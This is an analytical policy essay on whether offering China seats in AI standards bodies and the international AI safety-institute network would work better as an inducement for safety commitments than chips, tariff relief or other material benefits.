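# Seats in AI standards bodies and the safety-institute network as an inducement for China

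## What is being offered, and which bodies are involved

Committees of engineers and officials write much of the detail in the rules for artificial intelligence. Standards bodies specify how to build, test and manage AI systems, and government-backed institutes work out how to check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. A country with a place in these bodies has some influence over what companies elsewhere will treat as normal practice. Governments that want China to accept limits on dangerous AI could therefore offer it a recognized part in writing the rules, instead of, or in addition to, chips, technology or market access.

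A government that wants a particular commitment from China has to decide what to offer in return. The commitment might be that Chinese developers test their most capable models before release, or that Beijing warn other governments of serious AI accidents. China already builds AI close to the frontier, unlike a country with no AI industry, for which computing power or technical training would be the obvious offer. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, and that it had over 6,200 AI companies. Xinhua is the state news agency, and its figures measure size rather than quality. Still, a country with an industry that large has less need of ordinary help and more to lose from limits on AI.

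### What a seat carries

An inducement is a benefit that one side offers on condition that the other side does something it would not otherwise do. A committee post that China already holds therefore cannot be offered as an inducement. If other governments would admit China anyway, because they think the work goes better with Chinese engineers involved, then admission may be wise, but it is not an inducement either.

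Some commitments may need no inducement. In November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. AsiaOne did not report any concession made in exchange. Each government may simply have wanted the other to follow the same rule.

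A rule-writing seat is a recognized right to take part in drafting, deciding or leading work on shared rules, standards or test methods. A seat can give its holder a say, standing and access, and a body can grant any of these without the others.

A say in a standards body means influence over the text, through votes, the right to draft, and posts such as chair or editor. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives different shares of that influence to the companies and universities that join its standards arm, ITU-T. Under ITU's *Membership categories*, a full "sector member" may contribute to every study group (the committees that draft ITU-T standards), chair one, and take part in final decisions. An "associate" pays less and picks one study group, where it can submit proposals, comment on drafts and serve as editor, but it cannot become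 chair or take part in the final decision. Universities may attend all the study groups but also have no part in the final decision. These classes apply to organizations, not states, but negotiators could divide an offer to a state along similar lines, and "participation" in a communiqué might mean any of these levels of access.

Standing is recognition as an equal, which can matter to a government even when there is no text to negotiate. Access means information and contacts, such as documents, meetings and knowing whom to call at the institute that ran a test. A country can get one without the other, as happened when an international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, says that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings but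 China was not on the list of members. The experts therefore had some access, but their government had no standing in the group and no formal say in what it did next.

Material benefits, as distinct from a say or standing, are chips, technology, money or market access, and they take up much of the bargaining between Washington and Beijing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 produced a framework for cutting tariffs on 30 billion US dollars of trade and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, while disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier processor from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip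 industry. In the same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits further, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent speaks for one side of the negotiation, and orders may be low because Beijing does not want to depend on American chips at all, or because it wants better ones than the H200.

Seats also differ from goods because an American negotiator who promised China a seat would need others to supply it. The US government can grant or refuse a chip licence on its own authority, but it does not control posts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the American member is a private organization, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In the network of safety institutes, the United States is one of ten members.

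### The venues

ISO and its sister organization, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish technical standards, which are agreed written specifications of how to build, test or manage a product. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Each country has one national member body, which proposes and votes on the texts. China's is the Standardization Administration of China. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee for AI is SC 42. ISO lists ANSI, the US member, as the subcommittee's secretariat and an American, Wael Diab, as its chair until the end of 2027. China has taken part from early on. Diab (2019) counted it among 22 participating members, alongside the United States, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists Ning Sun of China as convenor of one of the five regular working groups.

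China and the United States both still take part in the parent committee, JTC 1, despite their rivalry over chips. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, reports in *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* that China sent 29 experts to the November 2025 plenary in Chengdu and that Americans were among the more than 100 delegates. The committee's papers for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo again list both countries as participating members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

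China belongs to ITU directly, as one of its 194 member states. ITU has long worked by consensus, according to its *Member States*. It became part of the UN family in 1949 and, unusually for a UN agency, also admits companies, according to its own history. China also treats ITU, ISO and IEC as proper places to set AI rules. Its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance named all three as bodies to use for international standards, according to ANSI's summary, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

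An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for risks, whatever its official name. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) brings such institutes together to compare and develop methods for measuring what advanced AI can do. China is not one of its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025).

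One of two relevant bodies China has set up is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a consortium of eight research institutions that appeared in February 2025. CnAISDA says it represents China in dialogue with institutes abroad. DigiChina found no clear sign at the time that it was a formal government office, though the state supervises all of its member institutions.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

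### Timeline

- **2017:** ISO and IEC set up SC 42. It meets for the first time in April 2018.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A Chinese vice minister of science and technology leads a delegation of academics, and China signs the closing declaration, which supports an "internationally inclusive" research network on the safety of advanced AI.
- **November 2024:** The Network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco, without China as a member.
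- **February 2025:** CnAISDA appears, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **December 2025:** The Network's members announce its new name after a meeting in San Diego.
- **July 2026:** WAICO's founding members sign its agreement in Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI.

The September agreement gave Beijing a direct channel to Washington outside all of these bodies. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed on an AI safety channel while their trade talks continued (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says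 dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent listed the talks' aims as preventing misunderstandings, keeping human judgment in control, alerting each other to serious incidents and sharing best practices for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The Network also works on testing, so if the talks deliver on that last aim, China will get some of the access that a Network seat would bring without joining.

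### What "inclusion" would mean

An offer of inclusion means something different in each venue. China is already a member of ISO and IEC, so other countries could offer it more influence there, such as further posts or support for Chinese proposals. Even that would be hard to guarantee, because national bodies, not governments, cast the votes. At ITU, China has the same formal membership as 193 other states. An offer there might mean backing a Chinese candidate for a post, or agreeing that ITU should take up a subject that Western governments would rather leave to ISO or industry.

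Joining the Network's ten members would give China standing and a say that it now lacks, so a seat there comes closer to being an inducement than a seat in any of the other venues. However, the seat would cover methods for measuring AI, and a say over methods is worth less than a say over limits, unless governments later base limits on those methods.

With WAICO the roles are reversed, because China is the host and a Western government could offer to join, send observers or treat the organization as a legitimate place to set AI rules. WAICO may also strengthen China's outside option, which is the best result it can get without the deal on offer. China has less reason to make concessions to join a ten-member group if it can convene 29 governments in Shanghai.

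American policy further limits what can be offered. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China was seeking a larger part in shaping AI rules worldwide. As long as that position holds, Washington can hardly offer Beijing a share in writing binding international rules, because it opposes them. That leaves technical standards, test methods and bilateral talks. European governments, Japan or Canada might be willing to go further, but they do not control American chips, which would be the main alternative inducement to a seat.

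There are three main views on whether governments should make the offer. The first is that a say in the rules matters more to Beijing than goods, because China can make or buy most goods, but only other countries can accept it as an author of the rules. The second is that material benefits matter more, because chips and market access change what Chinese companies can do, while a committee seat mostly does not. The third is that governments should not offer China a place in the Network at all, because the Network's members can speak frankly about the weaknesses of advanced models only while China stays outside.

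## The case that a say in the rules is worth more to Beijing than goods

The argument for offering China a seat before offering it goods has four premises:

1. China can increasingly make the goods on offer, or buy them elsewhere.
2. China cannot give itself a say in rules that other countries write.
3. China's leaders want that say, and state so in public.
4. A seat costs the governments that offer it less than goods of equal value to Beijing would.

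If all four hold, a government gets more from China, relative to what it gives up, by offering a seat than by offering goods. This could be true even if Beijing would rather have chips. Advanced chips might be worth a great deal to China and still make a poor offer, because a government that fears their military use would consider supplying them a large sacrifice.

The first premise holds for most goods. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. China also gives away the kind of help a poorer country might ask for. In his keynote speech at the same conference, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). Advanced chips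 are the exception. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes self-reliance in high-performance chips a goal, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which suggests that China has not yet achieved it.

The second premise is somewhat too strong, because China can gain some influence in international standards bodies without Western consent. It writes its own national standards and can persuade other countries to use them one at a time. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, counts 90 agreements on standards that China had signed with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. Countries that adopt Chinese specifications are then more likely to support them in international bodies. However, China cannot make a regulator in Washington or a buyer in Germany treat a Chinese text as the normal reference. Clingendael thinks China wants to reshape the existing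 bodies gradually from within, which suggests that Beijing still values what they can offer.

### Discourse power in China's policy texts

Chinese officials use the term *huàyǔ quán* (话语权) for what the third premise describes. It is usually translated as "discourse power" or, about as often, "the right to speak", because the last character can mean either "power" or "right". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) also lists a looser translation, "seat at the table".

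The ambiguity matters for bargaining because a government that lacks the right to speak wants to be admitted to the discussions, while one that has the right but lacks the power wants others to adopt its proposals. In 2017 Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Central Party School's newspaper that China already had the right to express itself internationally, and legitimate channels for doing so, but needed more power.

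Xi has used the term "discourse power" since 2013, at first mainly about the media. He told a conference on propaganda work that China should strengthen its discourse power internationally, and that the West was strong and China weak in global public debate. Officials have also applied the term to technology. In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), told the national committee for information security standards that "whoever sets standards has discourse power", as DigiChina records. *Chinese discourse power* (2022), a study from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, divides the idea into a "power to speak" and a "power to be heard". Other governments can grant China the power to speak by giving it a committee post, but its power to be heard depends on whether anyone accepts what it proposes there.

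In four policy texts from 2021 to 2026, China's leaders ask for influence over common rules or standards. The Chinese text of Xi's 2026 speech does not contain the term 话语权, and the English versions of the other three texts contain neither of its usual translations.

The earliest is the national standardization outline of October 2021, which the Communist Party's Central Committee issued together with the State Council, China's cabinet (CSET's *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021)). In a full unofficial translation, SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), the government orders research on AI standards and tells Chinese companies and institutes to take an active part in international standards organizations. It also wants such organizations to set up in China. By 2025, China was to convert more than 85% of international standards into domestic ones.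 If officials meet that target, most of what international committees agree on will also become Chinese standards. Beijing therefore has a defensive reason to want a say in drafting them, whatever its ambitions abroad.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. It calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries in AI development and governance, and supports discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023)). It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI, though a network for comparing safety tests does not obviously do this. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the Initiative drew up blueprints for international rule-making, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns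 over AI development* (2023).

SESEC reports that in November 2023 Gao Lin, a director at the Cyberspace Administration, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards. The government's guidelines for AI industry standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), cited the 2021 outline and the 2023 Initiative as policies to carry out. Their stated aim is to seize an early lead in the AI industry, which is a more commercial purpose than anything in the Initiative.

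China's July 2025 action plan contains one proposal close to the work of the safety institutes. It encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025)). Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results, so a safety test from a Chinese laboratory would count abroad. The plan lists this as a way to support developing countries and leaves open whether Western governments would take part.

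In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked countries to align their "governance rules and technical standards" (治理规则、技术标准) and to agree on a global framework "at an early date". He also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. Four months earlier, the new draft five-year plan had repeated Beijing's commitment to set up a global organization for AI standards and ethical norms, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

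The third premise is well supported. For at least five years, Chinese leaders have asked for a larger say in the rules, both in speeches to foreigners and in documents that Chinese officials have to carry out. But they don't offer a concession in return in any of the four texts.

### How a standard pays its author

A popular saying in China holds that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards. Seaman (2020) cites it as a sign of how closely Chinese policymakers connect standards with economic power.

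AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and agents from different companies will need a way to identify themselves to each other. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in DigiChina's forum that she heard participants at the Shanghai conference ask which technical standards should govern dealings between agents from different countries. Suppose a Chinese company has already built a method for identifying agents, its engineers help draft the international standard, and the committee adopts most of what they propose.

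The company first gains time, because its products comply on the day the standard is published while competitors have to redesign theirs. It may also have chosen a method that suits its other software, in which case competitors will continue to face extra costs.

A company that holds a patent on a step the standard requires may collect royalties, because everyone who follows the standard needs a licence. ISO, IEC and ITU ask patent holders to license such patents either free of charge or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so the company can charge its competitors but is not supposed to shut them out. Such royalties are a large business in mobile telephony. They will probably be much smaller for many AI standards, because a standard on managing AI risks consists mostly of procedures that offer little to patent, such as keeping records and assigning responsibility.

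A standard matters even to companies that never intended to use it when their customers require it. Hospitals, banks and public agencies may cite it in contracts because that is easier than writing their own specifications. The 2021 outline directs Chinese officials to cite standards in procurement, certification and market access (SESEC). In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu (2024) points out that some markets are usually closed to products that do not comply, and concludes that a country that leads in setting standards can gain an edge in world trade.

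Trade law adds some pressure on governments to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Rules that follow the standard for such an aim are presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member can try to rebut that presumption. A government that departs from the standard may have to justify its decision. A voluntary standard thus becomes the starting point for national law in many countries.

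This last mechanism is weaker for AI than for most technologies. The agreement covers goods, but companies sell much of today's AI as an online service, which comes under other trade rules. An international standard would therefore constrain regulators of robots, cars and medical devices that contain AI more than regulators of large models that people use over the internet. But most proposed safety commitments concern those large models.

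A standard can also reflect its author's political preferences. Zhu cites a Chinese technical document on generative AI that lists content violating "core socialist values" first among five main security risks. The drafters took the five risks from government regulations. A foreign committee would be unlikely to copy that item, but safety tests also require judgments about which abilities count as dangerous, which languages to test in and what result counts as a pass.

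The head start and the royalties go to companies and benefit the state indirectly, through exports and taxes, while political influence and recognition go to the state itself. A seat in the network of safety institutes would bring mostly influence and recognition, because the network's members compare test methods and do not publish product standards. The seat's commercial value would rise only if ISO or a large regulator later adopted one of those methods.

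A seat would also have to give China real influence over the text to bring the benefits described here. Clingendael stresses that taking part in a committee does not guarantee influence over the result, and that holding its secretariat, which helps to set the agenda, matters more. Observer status would give China almost none of these benefits.

### What a seat costs the governments that offer it

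Rühlig finds in *Technical Standardization* that great powers compete over standard-setting, even though its "inclusionary" logic makes it a surprising place for them to do so. One good standard that everyone uses is better than two that conflict, and a seat appears to be a small concession because it transfers no hardware and costs hardly any money.

Everyone gains when products work together, but only one side can have a head start, and some other company has to pay the royalties that a Chinese company collects. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because insofar as a seat is valuable to Beijing for commercial reasons, it harms the countries whose companies compete with China's. The premise is more plausible for recognition and consultation, which Beijing can enjoy without taking sales from anyone.

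Some governments also see a political drawback to giving China a say. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government complained that too many international efforts on AI governance had been "influenced by Chinese companies attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance", as quoted in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in July and August 2025* (2025). An administration with that view would be making a real concession by accepting another Chinese chair. Zhu likewise expects friction if China promotes norms that the EU considers incompatible with European values.

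A seat has an advantage over chips because the giver can limit it, while nobody can recall chips once they ship. A chair serves a fixed term, and members can admit a country to one working group before considering the next. But a published standard may stay in use long after the chair who oversaw it has left, so a badly judged offer could still do harm after the term ended.

### Who holds the view

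Few people defend all four premises together. The third comes from Chinese officials and scholars, and Wang Xiujun's remark about standards states it very directly. Western researchers supply much of the evidence that influence over standards is valuable, but they mostly present it as a warning. DFRLab wants democracies to put more effort into the bodies where China has been gaining ground, and Clingendael worries that the EU is falling behind. Someone who wants to offer China a seat can use their evidence that Beijing values influence, but has to address their preference that Beijing have less of it.

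Others want China included because they think it would make everyone safer. Lu comes close to this view in DigiChina's forum, arguing that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns, and that Washington and Beijing may start to want some of the same things on AI safety, as they do on few other subjects. Her argument could easily be extended to support inviting Chinese experts to work on tests simply because the tests would be better and more laboratories would use them.

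A seat can serve as an inducement only if the government offering it is willing to withhold it. That government would have to make membership conditional on, say, China agreeing to have its most capable models tested before release, and keep China out if it refused. Anyone who wants China included for safety reasons would find that perverse, because the world would then get neither the testing commitment nor China's cooperation. If the government itself held that view, Beijing could see that it wanted China included anyway and wait for it to drop the condition. A stronger safety case for including China therefore makes the seat harder to use as an inducement.

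### Would Beijing pay?

Beijing describes participation as a right, and governments do not like to make concessions to obtain what they consider theirs by right. If all countries are entitled to equal rules, as the 2023 Initiative states, then Beijing can protest any condition on China's entry as unjust. Requiring a concession might also reduce the seat's value to China, which would want it partly as recognition that it is an equal. If China had to make a special concession to get in when the other members did not, it would have been publicly treated as less than an equal.

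The best reply uses Zhang's distinction between a right and a power. Beijing can insist that it has a right to attend and still know that no principle entitles it to a particular chair, or to other countries' support for its drafts. Those are favours, which governments routinely trade in international organizations. Beijing would also receive an offer better if all members took on the same commitment as China. This reply works well for ISO and ITU, where China is already a member and wants more influence, but less well for the network of safety institutes, where the offer would be admission itself, which Beijing could say it should never have been denied.

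The official texts also may not show what Beijing would give up for more influence, since a government can call for a fairer system without giving anything up. DFRLab argues that China's language about inclusion mainly serves its leaders' own goals, and Lu leaves open whether the new attention to safety will lead to action. Beijing could sincerely want more influence and still refuse to slow down its AI companies to get it.

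China backs its policy texts on standards with money, which makes them hard to dismiss as rhetoric. According to Clingendael, central and regional governments reportedly pay companies each year for leading the development of standards, and Beijing aims to lead more than 100 international standards projects by 2030. But the payments also inflate the number of proposals, and people who work in standards bodies told Clingendael's researchers that the Chinese proposals are not always good. Subsidies are also a small sacrifice compared with a limit on the country's most capable models, so Beijing's willingness to pay them does not show that it would accept such a limit in exchange for more influence.

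Who in China would bear the burden of a deal also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) saw reasons to take seriously Beijing's promise of a larger role for industry in standards, and Zhu found that research institutes and private companies now draft the national AI standards under state guidance. A commitment to test models before release would fall on some of the same companies. They might accept it in exchange for a standard that helped them sell abroad. They would have much less reason to accept it in exchange for a place among the safety institutes, because the government would get the recognition while they faced the delays. Beijing would have to decide that the recognition was worth imposing those delays.

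## The case that material benefits weigh more

There are two main reasons to offer China material benefits before a seat. A safety commitment would slow down Chinese companies that are already short of computing power, and chips would compensate them directly. China's negotiators have also put most of their effort into export controls, tariffs and market access.

### What the chip shortage costs

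A developer needs thousands of specialized chips to train an advanced model and more to run it for customers. With fewer or slower chips, the developer can test fewer ideas and serve fewer paying users.

Chinese AI chips are improving but still lag behind the leading foreign ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of Asia Society essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, reports that practitioners at the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind. Chinese companies therefore still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad. These chips are a newer generation than the H200. Companies that use Huawei's chips lose engineering time adapting their software to them.

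The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting from overseas data centres, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The US rule of 16 November 2026 threatens both sources. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exporters will also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington suspects that buyers there pass them on.

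No seat could replace a supply of chips. A seat among the safety institutes might even be worth less to a country without that supply, because testing advanced models also takes chips. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American restrictions leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for safety testing. This is plausible, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

Still, Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). An offer of chips would therefore have to include something clearly better than Huawei's products.

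### What China has asked for

In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended export controls on rare earths, which many high-tech products require, and promised to buy American farm goods, while the United States cut some tariffs, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). China's pledges include buying 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028, and Trump said in May 2026 that China would also buy 200 Boeing aircraft, The Business Times reported in *What’s on the agenda when Xi and Trump meet in Washington*.

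Before meeting Trump in Washington in September 2026, Xi wanted looser export restrictions on the most advanced chips and a permanent end to US arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Associated Press (Madhani, Tang and Price, *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little*, 2026). At the White House, he said he hoped Chinese companies would be "treated fairly" in the United States (Geo News, *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis*, 2026).

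None of China's official accounts of the talks from September to November 2026 mentions a request for a seat in a standards body or the safety-institute network. At the White House, Xi asked for a longer list of cooperation and a shorter list of issues in trade, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The results of the visit included tariff cuts, the AI dialogue and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In a video call on 6 November, China expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic and trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Two weeks later in Shenzhen, Xi called for more communication on trade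 and on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

This silence about seats is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same accounts do not mention chips by name either. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that his side had taken export controls related to national security "off the table". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that their absence was strange, since Xi used to raise them regularly with President Joe Biden. Yet when Washington tightened the controls in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing can evidently care a great deal about an issue and still leave it out of a summit readout. It also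 has little reason to ask Washington for a seat, because Washington cannot grant one alone.

Private conversations give a more detailed picture. Graylin ranked what Chinese contacts in Shanghai wanted from the United States by how often and how strongly they raised it:

1. The removal of Chinese companies from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists.
2. Access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.
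3. Joint investment, both in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries.
4. Restraint on both sides in competitive practices, including the aggressive exporting by Chinese companies that alarms their foreign rivals.

The ranking does not include a seat in standards bodies or the safety-institute network. Several contacts did show some interest in common rules, bringing up without prompting an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The ranking comes from one visitor's conversations, and people naturally ask an American for things that America controls. It may also reflect what companies want more than what the government wants, since Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off the lists.

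China's use of its leverage is better evidence of its priorities than its requests are, because using leverage also harms China. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. Its exporters lost American customers, and American buyers gained a reason to look for other suppliers. Beijing has not publicly threatened anything similar over its exclusion from the network of safety institutes.

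However, Beijing seems for now to value tariff relief and stable relations more than immediate retaliation over chips. It suspended the minerals ban under the Busan truce, and on 24 November 2026, eight days after the new American chip rule, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", but should hold off on restricting rare earths again because that would destroy the truce.

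### Permitted chips that China has not bought

Bessent says Chinese customers have ordered few of the H200s that Washington allows them to buy, which is odd if chips are so valuable to China. The resistance comes partly from the Chinese side. The Korea Times describes "entrenched opposition" in both the United States and China to restoring Nvidia's and AMD's access to the Chinese market. TrendForce projects that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

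People who think a say in the rules is worth more than goods can cite this evidence. A government that lets permitted chips go unsold does not seem desperate for them, and it would probably concede little on AI safety to get more.

But China can turn down one chip and still want other material benefits. If Beijing discourages purchases to guarantee Huawei a market, it is giving up computing power now for a stronger chip industry later, which is also a material goal. Companies may also be ordering few H200s because renting Blackwell chips abroad is a better option, one that the November rule may take away.

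Future orders should help to show why Chinese companies have bought so few H200s. If Washington enforces the rule and they start to order the chips in large numbers, they were probably holding back because they had access to something better. If orders stay low while computing power becomes scarcer, official policy is the more likely reason. The low orders show that a licence for the H200 is a weak inducement, but neither result would show how Beijing ranks chips against a seat, because nobody is offering a seat in exchange for the same concession.

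### How much of a seat's value is commercial

One could object that the comparison between seats and material benefits is badly posed, because much of what a country gains from writing standards comes through sales and royalties. The claim that Beijing wants seats more than goods may only mean that it wants future sales more than present ones.

If China chaired a standards committee whose texts no customer or regulator would ever use, the post would bring Chinese companies almost nothing. Whatever Beijing would still give up to obtain it is the value of standing. Anything more that Beijing would give up for a normal chair is for what the post leads to.

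The commercial value of a seat counts as a material benefit, but a weak one, because any money would arrive years later and depend on other countries adopting the resulting standard. A tariff cut brings benefits as soon as it takes effect, so a government that wanted to offer China a commercial benefit would usually do better to offer the tariff cut.

A seat can offer China standing, which a shipment of chips cannot. The argument that a seat is worth more than material benefits must therefore rest on standing, and perhaps on some political influence over how other countries test AI. This claim is narrower than the one its supporters usually make, and none of the evidence about patents or market share supports it.

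Material concessions can also confer standing. Graylin's contacts described removing companies from American lists as a small concession for Washington but highly symbolic for Beijing. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September visit that reciprocity between the two countries means that neither stands above the other, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times. A tariff deal in which each side cuts duties on $30 billion of the other's goods fits that description. If Beijing can get recognition through trade talks, it has less need to seek it through seats in AI standards bodies or the safety-institute network.

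### Whose preference?

"Beijing prefers" is shorthand for a decision involving several ministries with different interests. Their published responsibilities suggest how each might rank the two kinds of offer, but the ministries could tell the leadership something quite different in private.

The foreign ministry has the most to gain from international standing. It published the Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2025 action plan, and its diplomats would present admission to an international body as a success. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the companies that need chips. It also works on AI industry standards, so it would probably welcome a post in ISO that helped those companies and care much less about a seat in the safety-institute network.

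The State Administration for Market Regulation oversees the Standardization Administration, which is China's member in ISO. More Chinese chairs and editors would be a direct measure of its success, whereas a chip licence would not help its work. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the content AI systems may produce. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information. An agency with those priorities might want influence over content standards, but would be less interested in tests of whether a model could escape human control.

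These interests overlap in practice. The foreign ministry and the commerce ministry both opposed the November chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so diplomats who care about standing also care about chips. American negotiators have also noticed differences within the Chinese government over the Busan deal. Greer said in October that some parts seemed engaged in carrying it out while others were "quite bureaucratic", as The Straits Times reports in *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*.

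How China values an offer may depend on who receives it. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic and trade talks with Washington, and his team also discussed AI with the Americans in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). An American proposal for a seat would probably go first to officials who spend most of their time on tariffs and export controls. The same proposal from Britain, which coordinates the safety-institute network, might go to the foreign ministry or the science ministry, which might receive it more favourably.

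A commitment that slowed China's leading developers would presumably need approval from Xi and the rest of the top leadership. Their preference matters most, and they may want something other than seats or material benefits. The Straits Times points out that Xi has domestic reasons to want calm relations with the United States, with a leadership congress due in 2027. He might accept an AI commitment mainly to protect those relations.

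### What would reveal a preference

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what someone chooses rather than says. China's choices would reveal its preference here only if the same leaders faced the same demanding request twice, with a different reward each time.

Suppose the Network's members offer China membership if it agrees to let outside experts test its most capable models before release, and Beijing refuses. Washington then offers licences for Blackwell chips in return for the same commitment, and Beijing accepts. China's leaders must have thought the chips justified the commitment and the seat did not. If they had instead refused the chips and accepted the seat, that would be equally strong evidence that they valued the seat more.

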